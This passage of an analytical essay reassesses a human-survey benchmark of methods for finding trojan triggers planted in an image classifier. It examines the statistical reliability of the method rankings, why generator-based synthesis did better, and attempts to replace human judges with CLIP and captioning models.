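They also conclude that visualizing inner neurons was less effective than visualizing the target neuron. The CPPN results support this, with scores of 0.24 for inner neurons and 0.37 for the target neuron. The Fourier results can't show which choice is better, because both scored 0.12, the level of guessing. The authors' descriptions of the middle of the ranking also vary. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, written for a later contest on the same network, names adversarial patches among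 the relatively successful methods, although target CPPN visualization had scored higher.

### How to read a single rate

If all 100 people in a group guessed at random, about 12 or 13 of them would be right, but the exact number would vary from one group to the next. The standard error of a rate measures that variation:

SE = √[r(1 − r)/n]

With r = 0.125 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.033. About 95% of groups that guessed would score within two standard errors of 0.125, or about 0.06 to 0.19. The scores of 0.12 for TABOR on the smiley and 0.19 for inner CPPN on the green star are therefore consistent with guessing.

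Casper and colleagues give 0.05 as an upper bound on the standard error for all their results, because the error is largest at a rate of 0.5, where it is 0.05. They don't report how many people failed the attention check. If ten people in a group had failed, the bound would rise only to 0.053.

Of the 108 rates for single methods, 48 are above the range for guessing, 34 are inside it and 26 are below it. Those 26 are hard to explain as bad luck. A group guessing at random would give at most one correct answer about once in 40,000 tries, yet this happened with the fork, the apple, the strawberry and all four styles. The formula that corrects for lucky guesses also gives impossible results for rates this low, since a rate of 0.01 would mean that −13% of people had recognised the trigger.

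Something in these images must have led the participants to the wrong answer. Casper gave Filan the example of the fork trigger, for which RFLA-Gen produced something like a pile of spaghetti in the middle of the image, in front of a grey background with stripes like the tines of a fork. Only one person in 100 answered "fork", and Casper recalled that the participants had chosen "bowl".

He thought he would probably have said "fork" himself, because he knows that stripes tend to set off feature detectors inside networks, though he said he might be speculating. If he is right, the image did contain evidence of the trigger, and an untrained viewer looked at the wrong part of it. The survey counts that as a complete failure, the same as an image with no such evidence.

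A very low rate is worse for an engineer than one near 0.125. She knows she has learned nothing from images that look like noise, but the spaghetti might lead her to spend a day testing bowls.

Rates in the middle are also ambiguous because Casper and colleagues published only the share of people who answered correctly, not how many chose each wrong answer. With RFLA-Perturb, 37% chose the green star, which was correct. If the other 63% split evenly over the seven wrong options, the star was by far the most popular answer, and anyone who relied on the most popular answer would have found the trigger. But if 45% chose the same wrong option, the most popular answer was wrong.

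A rate above 0.5 removes this doubt, because no other option can have been more popular. Single methods exceeded 0.5 in 24 of 108 cases. For each of the eight patch and natural-feature triggers, a majority could recognise the trigger from at least one method's images. No single method achieved this for any of the style triggers.

### Style triggers and accidental agreement

The nine methods average 0.14 on the style triggers, close to the 0.125 expected from guessing, but the individual rates are too spread out to look like guessing. If everyone had picked at random, about 34 of the 36 rates would lie between 0.06 and 0.19. Only 10 do, while 12 are higher and 14 are lower.

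People evidently had reasons for their choices, but on average those reasons had little to do with the trigger. Someone who sees an image of coloured speckle and has to match it with one of eight textures will pick the most speckled one. The method then gets a high score if that texture is the right answer and a score close to zero if it isn't.

Casper and colleagues suspect that this explains TABOR's results. TABOR had the best average of any method on styles, 0.27, and 45% of its group correctly chose jelly beans. But the researchers describe its images as essentially random noise, which they think may have resembled the right option more than it did the others.

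The rest of the table gives this suspicion some support. After TABOR, adversarial patches (0.33) and inner Fourier visualization (0.26) had the highest rates for jelly beans. For the jaguar's coat, the two Fourier versions scored highest (0.35 and 0.30), and TABOR came third. None of these methods uses an image generator, and all of them can produce fine speckle. Jelly beans and a jaguar's spots are both textures made of many small blobs. The generator-based methods, whose images look much less like noise, scored between 0.00 and 0.11 on the same two triggers.

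Picture options may have made accidental matches easier. A participant can compare speckle directly with the texture in a picture of jelly beans, but not with the word "apple". On the natural features, where the options were words, none of TABOR's rates rose above the range for guessing.

TABOR may still have recovered something real. The elephant-skin and jelly-bean trojans worked on at least 96% of validation photographs, so the network responded strongly to them, which TABOR could exploit, and the researchers had adjusted TABOR specifically for styles. Showing people images from a clean network would settle this. If 45% of them also saw jelly beans in TABOR's images of an ordinary "ruler" class, the score would reflect the answer options rather than the trojan.

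In the follow-up report, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) raise a different possibility, that these styles may be too hard for crowdworkers to identify with any tool. Researchers could check this by showing people photographs that had actually gone through style transfer. People who couldn't match a piggy bank restyled with jelly beans to a picture of jelly beans would probably fail with a synthesized image too, and the low scores would then be due more to the difficulty of the question than to the methods. Neither report describes such a test.

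### How far twelve trojans can separate the methods

RFLA-Perturb averaged 0.47 and target CPPN averaged 0.37. Whether that gap is reliable depends on what would change if someone reran the test.

If the same survey were given to different people, the gap of 0.10 would almost certainly remain. Each average comes from about 1,200 answers, and if those answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is around 0.014, about a seventh of the gap.

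New trojans are a different matter. An engineer's network will have other faults, so she needs to know whether RFLA-Perturb tends to do better in general. For that, the sample size is twelve, however many people answered the questions. These are the differences between the two methods on each trigger, in favour of RFLA-Perturb where positive:

| Trigger | Difference | Trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
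| Smiley | −0.35 | Jelly beans | +0.05 |
| Clownfish | +0.18 | Wood grain | +0.26 |
| Green star | −0.36 | Fork | +0.15 |
| Strawberry | +0.09 | Apple | −0.08 |
| Jaguar | −0.20 | Sandwich | +0.74 |
| Elephant skin | +0.16 | Donut | +0.57 |

The standard deviation of these differences is 0.33. The standard error of their average is therefore

0.33/√12 ≈ 0.10,

the same size as the gap itself. A 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −0.11 to +0.31, which leaves room for target CPPN to be the better method. Without the sandwich, the lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04.

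With differences this variable, a test would need more than 40 trojans for a gap of 0.10 to be two standard errors from zero. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes the twelve triggers are a random sample of possible faults. The researchers picked them to be easy to recognise and used equal numbers of each type.

Larger gaps between methods are more reliable. RFLA-Perturb beats target-neuron Fourier visualization by 0.36, with a standard error of 0.11, and would probably do so again on a new set of trojans. Twelve trojans are enough to separate the best methods from the worst, but the order of the top four remains largely uncertain. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that using so few trojans makes their results sensitive to the experiment's design, but their upper bound of 0.05 on the standard error covers only the variation between participants.

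### Whether several methods together do better

The pooled survey had the highest average of the ten, 0.49. Casper and colleagues conclude that people who want to interpret networks should assemble a "toolbox" of methods instead of looking for a single best one. They argue that each method restricts its images in a different way, so together the methods give a more complete picture.

In the February 2023 preprint, Casper and colleagues stated without qualification that combinations of methods were the best overall. In the conference version, they added that the margin was not statistically significant. They were right, because the pooled survey's lead over RFLA-Perturb is 0.013, slightly less than the standard error of that lead even when only variation between participants is counted. The 2024 competition report again omits this caveat and states that ensembles tend to do better than any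 individual method.

MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's rules page, set 0.49 as the record for new methods to beat. The competition report describes this figure as the result of the "best method", but it came from nine methods and ninety images per question, while each entrant could submit only ten. The best result from ten images was 0.47.

The pooled survey did not beat the best single method on any trigger, but it was nearly always close behind, which gave it the highest average. For seven of the eight patches and natural features, exactly two methods scored higher than the pooled survey, and for the strawberry three did. The top methods varied by trigger. For example, Target CPPN came first on the smiley and last on the strawberry, and RFLA-Gen had a perfect score on the sandwich but only 0.01 on the fork.

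These results suggest that people could often find the clear images among the ninety, but that the other images distracted some of them. For the smiley trojan, 97% of people who saw only the ten target CPPN images chose the smiley, compared with 70% in the pooled survey, which mixed those images with eighty others. For the donut trojan, 86% of people who saw only the RFLA-Gen images chose the donut, compared with 45% in the pooled survey.

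Taking the best single method for each trigger gives an average of 0.72, but this isn't a fair measure of a toolbox's potential because the winners were picked after seeing the answers. An engineer who doesn't know the trigger can't choose this way. The effect of this selection is easiest to see on the style triggers, where the winners average 0.37 although the nine methods together did barely better than guessing.

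She could choose by past performance, using for each trigger whichever method did best on the other three triggers of the same type. For the smiley she would pick adversarial patches and score 0.26, and for the fork RFLA-Gen and score 0.01. Her average over all twelve triggers would be 0.41. This procedure is somewhat unfair to her, since leaving out a trigger removes the evidence in favour of the methods that did well on it. But it shows that a method's results on three trojans are a poor guide to its result on the fourth, which is consistent with the researchers' remark that successes and failures are hard to predict.

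Someone who picked one of the nine methods at random could expect a score of 0.29. The pooled survey's 0.49 is better, and getting it doesn't require knowing which method to trust. The case for using several methods is therefore fairly good for someone with no reason to prefer one of them, but weak for someone who already uses RFLA-Perturb.

Pooling all the methods' images in one question is also a crude way to combine the methods. An engineer could look at each method's images separately, list what each set suggests, and test the suggestions by pasting a smiley, a bowl or a fork into a few photographs and checking the network's label. A wrong suggestion would take only a few minutes to rule out, so what matters to her is how often the true trigger appears anywhere on her list. The surveys allowed one answer per question, so they did not measure this.

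## Why generator-based synthesis did better, and where it failed

RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE all use an image generator, and they had the three highest average identification rates of the nine methods. The generator may not be the reason, because the three also share other features, such as pasting small patches into photographs. Comparing pairs of similar methods gives better evidence. Each row below gives the average change in identification rate when the second method replaces the first.

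| Change of method | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch → RFLA-Perturb | +0.03 | −0.06 | +0.55 | +0.17 |
| Target Fourier → target CPPN | +0.50 | −0.08 | +0.35 | +0.26 |
| Inner Fourier → inner CPPN | +0.19 | −0.08 | +0.26 | +0.12 |
| RFLA-Perturb → RFLA-Gen | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| RFLA-Perturb → SNAFUE | −0.22 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.09 |

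### Adding a generator, or only a smoother image

An ordinary adversarial patch and RFLA-Perturb have nearly the same objective. The main difference is that RFLA-Perturb adjusts BigGAN's internal values instead of pixels. Ordinary patches scored 0.30 on average and RFLA-Perturb scored 0.47, with almost all of the gain coming from natural features. For the apple, sandwich and donut, ordinary patches scored 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06, while RFLA-Perturb scored 0.61, 0.99 and 0.61.

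The overall gain of 0.17 has a standard error of 0.12 across the twelve trojans, so it could disappear with a new set of triggers. The gain of 0.55 on natural features, with a standard error of 0.18, is more convincing, but it comes from only four triggers, and its 95% confidence interval barely includes zero.

RFLA patches also differ from the ordinary patches in that they start as pictures from BigGAN rather than as random pixels. Casper and colleagues (2023) may also have used RFLA's optional disguise penalties.

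Casper and colleagues' 2021 experiment on an untrojaned ResNet-50 controls for most of this. They made patches with and without the generator, keeping the transformations, the speckle penalty and the starting picture the same. The patches made without the generator still looked superficially like the objects they had started from, but they had more fine-grained patterns and less coherent objects, so starting from a realistic picture was not enough. The researchers compared the patches by eye, without a survey. They also used a second classifier's confidence as a rough measure of realism, and the versions that scored best combined the generator with disguise penalties. If RFLA-Perturb used those penalties in 2023, they may explain part of its success.

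The pixel-level patches were also the least effective at fooling the network. This is odd because every image BigGAN can generate is also a grid of pixels, so a perfect search over pixels should do at least as well on the images used for optimization. The pixel search must have stopped at worse solutions, or found patterns that worked less well on new photographs. The generator probably makes the search easier, as well as making the result easier to recognise.

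A constraint on the image can help even if it isn't learned from natural pictures. The Fourier and CPPN versions of target-neuron visualization maximize the same output neuron with the same software library, and neither uses a generator. Switching from Fourier to CPPN raises the average from 0.12 to 0.37, a larger gain than adding a generator gave adversarial patches. The CPPN isn't trained on photographs, but it makes smooth images easier to produce than speckled ones.

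Part of that gain may reflect settings for the Fourier version that were poorly tuned for the network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) point out in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that researchers developed the usual settings for feature visualization mainly on GoogLeNet, an older network. Casper and colleagues ran ready-made code on a ResNet-50, and it sometimes failed to produce an image for inner neurons.

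### How a generator narrows the search

Casper and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to their priors. A prior is a preference for some images over others that doesn't depend on the network under examination. The loss formula for the synthesis methods already contains one. Minimizing L + λR gives the same answer as maximizing

e^(−L) × e^(−λR),

and with the cross-entropy loss, e^(−L) is simply p, the network's confidence in the target class. The program therefore looks for an image that scores well on both confidence and the method's own preferences. A generator adds a much stricter preference, because any picture that it cannot produce is ruled out completely.

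Suppose a patch of meaningless speckle gives the trojaned network 0.98 confidence in "bullfrog", and a patch resembling the smiley gives it 0.95. A search over pixels should return the speckle. The same search using a generator returns the smiley-like patch if the generator can produce that patch but not the speckle.

A patch of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 colour values, and almost every way of choosing them produces speckle, which the synthesis method has to exclude. The classifier assigns confidences to these patches too, but its training on photographs did little to control those confidences, so some will be high for "bullfrog" by accident.

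BigGAN can still produce meaningless images. RFLA-Perturb changes the generator's internal values, and a large enough change can produce images unlike anything in its training data. An image can also be easy to recognize but show the wrong thing. RFLA-Gen's images for the fork trigger looked like spaghetti, and nearly everyone who saw them failed to identify the trigger as a fork.

### Natural features and drawn patches

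A generator should help most with natural features because they have no single arrangement of pixels. The network was trained on varied photographs of forks relabelled "cicada", so it had to rely on something those photographs share. BigGAN also learned from varied photographs, and changing its internal values tends to alter a whole part of an object at once.

The smiley and the green star are drawings with simple outlines, and the network was trained on hundreds of lightly altered copies of each. A few smooth areas of colour can approximate them, and a CPPN produces these easily. A generator trained on photographs is less likely to produce a flat cartoon. Target CPPN visualization scored 0.97 on the smiley and 0.73 on the star, compared with 0.62 and 0.37 for RFLA-Perturb.

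SNAFUE fits this pattern too. Replacing synthetic patches with natural pictures barely lowered the rate on natural features, but the rate fell from 0.62 to 0.34 on the smiley and from 0.37 to 0.04 on the star. A collection of mostly photographs probably contains few close matches for either.

The survey's answer options complicate this explanation, because participants chose among words when the trigger was a natural feature and among pictures when it was a patch. Any recognisable apple matches the word "apple", so word options favour methods that produce recognisable objects, while picture options may help the other methods. Casper and colleagues changed the trigger type and the answer format together, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

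Some natural features did not require a generator. Ordinary adversarial patches scored 0.90 on the fork, and target CPPN visualization scored 0.83 on the fork and 0.69 on the apple. Simple shapes may be enough to suggest a fork's distinctive outline or a smooth, round apple. Target CPPN scored only 0.25 on the sandwich and 0.04 on the donut, where all the wrong options were also food. The details that distinguish one food from another probably mattered more there, and the generator could supply them.

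### Near relatives of the triggers in ImageNet

Perhaps the generator-based methods did well because BigGAN, trained on ImageNet, had already learned to draw almost the same objects.

Casper and colleagues ensured that none of the natural-feature triggers was itself an ImageNet class, but some are very similar to one. ImageNet has a class for Granny Smiths, which are a kind of apple, and one for cheeseburgers, which many people would call sandwiches. The researchers did not say this about the patch triggers, and ImageNet has classes for strawberries and for anemone fish, another name for clownfish. If having the same or a similar class in ImageNet explains the results, triggers that have one should show higher success rates. The rates below are averages over RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE.

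| Trigger | Close ImageNet class | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich (natural) | Cheeseburger | 0.98 |
| Apple (natural) | Granny Smith | 0.85 |
| Donut (natural) | Bagel, by shape | 0.64 |
| Fork (natural) | Wooden spoon and ladle, by use | 0.57 |
| Clownfish (patch) | Anemone fish | 0.57 |
| Smiley (patch) | None | 0.56 |
| Strawberry (patch) | Strawberry | 0.29 |
| Green star (patch) | Starfish, by shape | 0.19 |

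As this explanation predicts, the natural features with an ImageNet class that is nearly an example of the trigger, the sandwich and the apple, scored higher than the donut and the fork. The patches don't follow this pattern, since the strawberry has its own class but scored lower than the smiley, which has no closely related class. Closely related classes may therefore have raised the scores on natural features, but they don't account for all the results.

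An engineer may be looking for something that ImageNet doesn't contain, such as the hospital tag on an X-ray. BigGAN might be unable to draw it, and the search would then return some other picture that raises the score. Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the quality of the generator ultimately limits their method. They could measure this limit by training a generator on images without apples, cheeseburgers, bagels and cutlery, then repeating the test on the same trojaned network.

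### Feature visualization without trojans

Other researchers have tested feature visualization on ordinary networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how well people could predict what activates a GoogLeNet feature map, a group of neurons that apply the same detector at different positions. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated one feature map and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

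In the first experiment, ten participants answered correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with natural photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with the photographs. Without any reference images, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who answered correctly 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with natural ones. With one reference image instead of eighteen, accuracy was about 64% for synthetic images and 73% for natural ones.

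These rates, like those in the trojan surveys, need a correction for guessing. With two options, a rate r means that a share 2r − 1 knew the answer, so 82% correct means that 64% knew it. In the trojan surveys, the Fourier versions' rate of 0.12 corresponds to nobody knowing the answer.

The tasks explain much of this difference. Someone who sees fine stripes in all the reference images can pick the more striped photograph without knowing what the stripes belong to. In the trojan survey, that person would have to connect the stripes with a fork. Borowski and colleagues also made their task as easy as they could by using photographs from opposite extremes of activation.

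They found no significant difference between lay people and participants who knew about these networks. This is weak evidence against Casper's expectation that experienced users would have done better in his surveys, although expertise may matter more for naming a trigger than for matching images.

Borowski and colleagues had intended natural photographs only as a simple baseline, but the trojan surveys had no equivalent. Casper and colleagues could have shown one group the validation photographs that most strongly activated the target neuron. This could not reveal patches or styles, because those photographs don't contain them, but it might have worked well for natural features. If forks are as common in the 50,000 validation photographs as in the training set, the detector would find about 33. The network would label about ten of them "cicada", along with the 50 photographs of real cicadas.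 Someone looking through the mistakes might well notice the forks without any synthesized images.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the matching task on a much larger scale. They tested 767 units from nine networks, including a ResNet-50. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. People answered correctly about 80% of the time with natural photographs and did worse with synthetic images for every network. For two networks, the researchers also made the task slightly harder by taking the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. With synthetic images, people then did little better than guessing.

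Results from one of the nine networks indirectly support the idea that meaningless patterns spoil the search. Its developers had trained this network, a ResNet-50, to resist small adversarial changes, so fewer meaningless patterns should activate it strongly. Its synthetic images were significantly more helpful than those from the ordinary ResNet-50, but natural photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic images from either network.

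Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did not test people. They examined whether a GoogLeNet processes a synthetic image for a class in the same way as photographs of that class. They visualized output neurons, as the target-neuron methods do. At each layer, they compared the activations for synthetic images and photographs, and scaled the similarity as

(S_synthetic − S_different) / (S_same − S_different).

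S_synthetic compares a synthetic image with photographs of its class, S_same compares photographs of the same class, and S_different compares photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a different class does. The scores were near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

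This is expected if the search finds unusual ways to raise a class score. Taking the same measurement on RFLA patches would directly test the generator's role. If the generator keeps the search close to natural pictures, its images should score higher in the middle layers than pixel-level patches do.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from such images. If a neuron's output always lies between 0 and 1, a person who guesses 0.5 for every new image will never be wrong by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, knowing which images produce the highest and lowest outputs cannot guarantee a smaller maximum error, because two networks can have the same extremes and behave quite differently in between.

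To find a trojan, an engineer only has to identify one feature that sets off the fault, not predict the network's output for every picture. The proof means that synthesis isn't guaranteed to succeed, but it could still succeed often.

### Forks, clownfish and inner neurons

RFLA-Gen scored 0.01 on the fork trigger and 0.10 on the clownfish trigger. RFLA-Perturb scored 0.98 and 0.93 on the same triggers with the same kind of generator, so generator-based search could find both. Retraining may explain RFLA-Gen's low scores, because it can move the generator further from natural pictures.

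RFLA-Gen also depends more on luck, because all its images come from one trained generator. If training settles on something like spaghetti, drawing a hundred samples from that generator won't correct the mistake. Its scores on the eight patch and natural-feature triggers were all either at least 0.69 or at most 0.16, which is consistent with this explanation. But target CPPN visualization shows nearly the same split, even though it starts each image afresh, so the scores alone don't establish the cause. Retraining the generator several times on the fork trojan would show whether its score of 0.01 was typical. The design has promise, since a modified RFLA-Gen later set the record in a competition on the same network.

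The inner-neuron methods failed for a different reason. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a feature through a pattern of activity across many neurons. Suppose a smiley raises the bullfrog score by 8 points, and 200 neurons contribute 0.04 points each. An image that strongly activates one of those neurons may show something else that activates it, so the smiley may appear in none of the ten images. The researchers also note that visualizing several inner neurons introduces features that have little to do with the trigger.

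People learned something about inner feature maps from the synthetic images that Borowski and colleagues showed them. An image of an inner neuron can therefore be informative about that neuron but useless for finding a trojan, because the neuron isn't a good proxy for the behaviour.

### Why the styles were so hard

Patch-based methods are poorly suited to style triggers. In a restyled photograph, the jelly bean texture covers the whole image. An inserted patch can contain a sample of that texture, but it covers only a small part of the image and cannot redraw the outline of the piggy bank around it.

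A ResNet-50 makes this worse because its penultimate layer averages each feature over all positions in the picture. Suppose the texture of jelly beans activates some feature with a strength of 1 wherever it appears. A fully restyled photograph then gives an average of 1, while a patch covering 8.2% of the picture gives 0.082. The patch would need a response about twelve times as strong to have the same effect. This is a simplification, because the response at each position also depends on its surroundings, but it suggests why a program would produce a patch with a stronger effect than jelly beans. The patch trojans don't have this problem, since the network learned them from patches of this size.

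Patch size cannot be the only reason, because five of the methods can fill the whole frame. The CPPN versions averaged 0.06 and 0.10 on styles, and the Fourier versions averaged 0.13 and 0.18. Casper and colleagues suspect that TABOR's 0.27 was partly coincidence. A CPPN favours smooth shapes over fine, repeated texture. The Fourier version can produce such texture, but it can also produce meaningless speckle, and viewers can't easily tell the two apart.

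SNAFUE scored only 0.21 on wood grain, even though more than a fifth of its candidates came from OpenSurfaces, a catalogue of surface appearances that should include plenty of wood. Having suitable pictures in the collection doesn't help much if the synthetic patches that guide the search are misleading.

### The authors' stake in the ranking

Stephen Casper led both the 2021 study that introduced RFLA-Perturb and the 2023 study that ranked that method first and introduced RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE. The two projects overlapped. In the 2021 paper, Casper and colleagues wrote that they were already working on a trojan-based benchmark.

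This can affect the results even without dishonesty. Researchers usually know how to get good images from a method they invented, and may have less experience with the alternatives. In this study, the researchers used ready-made code for feature visualization, although they tuned TABOR. They also chose triggers that people could easily recognise, which suits methods designed to produce recognisable features.

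Some details suggest the comparison was not seriously biased. Casper and colleagues drew the target classes at random, published their own methods' worst scores and gave every group the same answer options. Neither of their new methods beat the older RFLA-Perturb. However, Casper's thesis describes the two new techniques as more useful for finding trojans than other leading synthesis tools. The new techniques led target CPPN visualization by only about 0.04 and 0.01, far too little to establish that claim with twelve trojans.

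A separate team could settle how much a method's first-place result depended on its inventors' choice of test. The team would choose new triggers and answer options, and keep them secret until each method's developers had submitted their images. The developers would need equal computing time, and the triggers should include objects unlike anything in ImageNet.

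## Using a model in place of human judges

Casper and colleagues needed 100 new participants for each synthesis method, so a developer comparing twenty settings of a single method would need 2,000 people. Recruiting so many people also discourages researchers from testing more trojans, and the study's twelve were too few to rank the best methods. A program that answered the questions as people do would make much larger tests practical.

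### How CLIP took the survey

The researchers tried this with CLIP, a model that Alec Radford and colleagues published in 2021. CLIP has one network that turns images into embeddings and another that does the same for text. Training on captioned pictures makes a picture's embedding similar to its caption's, so a program can use CLIP to compare a picture with a word or another picture.

Casper and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each synthesized image and the eight answer options. They used the text network for the natural features, whose options were words, and the image network for the patches and styles, whose options were pictures. They then multiplied the similarities by a constant and applied softmax:

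pₖ = exp(c·sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(c·sⱼ)

Here sₖ is the similarity to option k, c is the constant, and pₖ is CLIP's confidence in that option. The sum covers all eight options.

The constant c does not affect which option ranks first, but it strongly affects the confidence. Suppose the true trigger has a similarity of 0.22 and each of the other seven options has 0.20. CLIP's confidence in the trigger is then 0.51 with c = 100 and 0.15 with c = 10. Casper and colleagues do not report the value they used.

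For seven of the nine methods, the score was CLIP's average confidence in the true trigger over all ten images. For the two inner-neuron methods, whose images each show a different neuron, the score was CLIP's confidence in the true trigger on only the image it classified most confidently. If CLIP gave that image 0.9 confidence in "bowl", the method could score at most 0.1 for the fork trigger, whatever its other nine images showed.

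### Where CLIP and people disagreed

CLIP's mean confidence in the correct option ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 across methods, while people's mean identification rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. Over all methods and trojans, CLIP averaged 0.13, about the same as the 0.125 it would have averaged by spreading its confidence evenly over the eight options.

Results differ greatly between triggers, which the averages don't show. In the table below, "average" covers all nine methods, and "highest" is the result for the best method on that trigger.

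| Trigger | People, average | People, highest | CLIP, average | CLIP, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Clownfish | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Green star | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Strawberry | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Jaguar | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Elephant skin | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Jelly beans | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Wood grain | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
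| Fork | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Apple | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Sandwich | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Donut | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The two columns of averages have a correlation of 0.53 across the twelve triggers, but only 0.16 without the clownfish and the sandwich.

CLIP often assigned high confidence to a wrong answer. In 78 of the 108 combinations of method and trojan, its confidence in the true trigger was below 0.125, the value that an even split among the options would give.

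Even the high scores for the sandwich are suspect. CLIP's confidence in "sandwich" was at least 0.63 for five methods, but for at least two of these, no more than 29% of people chose that answer. CLIP may have detected something that people missed, or it may have given "sandwich" a high score for any blurry picture when the alternatives were salad, pizza and other dishes. Running it on images of pure noise with the same eight options would help to distinguish these explanations.

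### Mean confidence and correct answers

Part of the gap between CLIP and people comes from scoring them differently. People earned a point for choosing the trigger, however unsure they were, while CLIP's score was its confidence in the trigger. If CLIP gives the trigger 0.30 and each of the other seven options 0.10 for every image, it always ranks the trigger first but scores only 0.30. If it gives the trigger 0.45 and one wrong option 0.55, it always ranks the trigger second but scores 0.45.

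People also saw all ten images at once and could rely on the clearest. Suppose CLIP's confidence in the trigger is 0.95 for one image and 0.125 for each of the other nine. The average is 0.21, but a person might well notice the clear image and answer correctly.

The difference in scoring cannot explain why CLIP did worse than people at identifying the fork. With RFLA-Perturb's images, 98% of people chose "fork", while CLIP's average confidence in it was at most 0.05 for every method. An option needs at least 0.125 confidence to come first among eight, so "fork" could have come first for at most four of the ten images averaged.

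Casper and colleagues concluded that people performed better and more consistently than CLIP, and recommended human trials until automated evaluation improved. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition*, which covered the follow-up contest, again reported results as shares of 100 human participants. Two entrants, Moore and Shriver, used CLIP for a different purpose, in a captioning tool that was part of their method for finding triggers.

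### Captions from BLIP and ChatGPT

CLIP could only choose from a list. Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE's pictures to test whether models could describe a common feature without a list. BLIP, an image-captioning model, captioned the ten pictures in each of five sets, and ChatGPT 3.5 summarized the captions.

| What people saw in the set | ChatGPT's summary, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | Cats in various settings and poses | Correct |
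| Young children | Children and babies in various settings and poses | Correct |
| Black and white birds | Birds in various settings and poses | Colours missing |
| Red or orange cars | Vehicles, mainly cars | Colours missing |
| Parallel lines | No clear common theme | Feature missing |

The important feature was the object itself in the two successful sets, but a colour or pattern in the three failures, which a caption can easily leave out. ChatGPT received only the captions, so if BLIP described a striped object without mentioning its stripes, ChatGPT could not recover them. A model that took all ten pictures as input would avoid this loss.

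Casper and colleagues judged a person "clearly superior" to this combination. They presented the trial as a proof of concept, and five sets are too few to estimate how often the approach would work. The captions and CLIP results also reflect the models available at the time. Newer multimodal models can take ten images and a question together, which is much closer to what the survey participants saw.

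### Automated measures since 2023

Zimmermann and colleagues released the responses from their large matching experiment so that researchers could develop measures that agree with people. They hoped such a measure could also help train more interpretable networks. They had already checked simple measures, including how sparse a unit's activations are, and found no meaningful relation to how well people understood the unit. Zimmermann and others published an automated measure of interpretability in 2024.

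*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports closer agreement with people. It uses models such as CLIP to estimate properties of parts of a network, such as how clear a part's concept is or whether the part responds to several unrelated concepts. In user studies, these estimates had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements, and estimates from newer, more capable versions of CLIP generally matched those judgements better. This suggests that the version of CLIP used in 2023 may have contributed to the poor results that year. But a correlation of 0.74 accounts for only about 55% of the variation in people's judgements, and judging whether a concept is clear is easier than naming a trojan's trigger.

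The SemanticLens measures also often outperformed the participants. This would help an engineer who only wants to find the fault, because a program can identify a fork where she sees spaghetti. But if researchers want to know whether a tool helps people, a program that recognizes more than people do would lead them to overestimate the tool's benefit.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies automated description beyond artificial networks, to neurons in the visual system of monkeys. It cites *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), a paper on automating the study of a network's features.

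Researchers who study language models now use other language models as judges. *ScopeSAE* (2026) evaluates sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features. For each method, the researchers sampled 100 features and gave GPT-4o the passages that activated each one most strongly. GPT-4o described each feature and scored it on a fixed scale. The researchers also compared its annotations with those of human annotators, because its scores would otherwise be unsupported. All the features had already passed filters for interpretability, so this check covers a narrower range of cases than a trojan test would, where some methods produce little more than speckle.

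Other researchers have kept human judges and reduced the cost. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) evaluates written explanations of vision neurons using importance sampling, which shows people the most informative inputs more often and then weights their answers so that this doesn't skew the result. This cut the labelling cost by a factor of about 30. Together with other savings, it reduced the estimated cost of comparing five explanation methods from $108,000 to $720.

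*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin and Goetschalckx, 2026) also relied on people to compare six vision models. It analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants, who predicted where a feature would respond in a new image or described what the feature represented. The two tasks produced strongly correlated rankings of the models.

Researchers could also spread each method's 1,200 or so answers in the trojan surveys over 48 trojans instead of twelve, with 25 answers for each. This would take about the same amount of participants' time and give a better idea of how the method would do on new faults. Planting 48 trojans in one network might damage it too much, but researchers could divide them among several networks.

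### Checking a model against people

*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) warns that a machine measure is hard to trust unless we thoroughly understand how it relates to measures of human cognition. The 108 published identification rates allow a first check of this relationship in the trojan test. A researcher could give a model the same images and options many times, shuffling the options, and compare how often it picks the trigger with how often people did.

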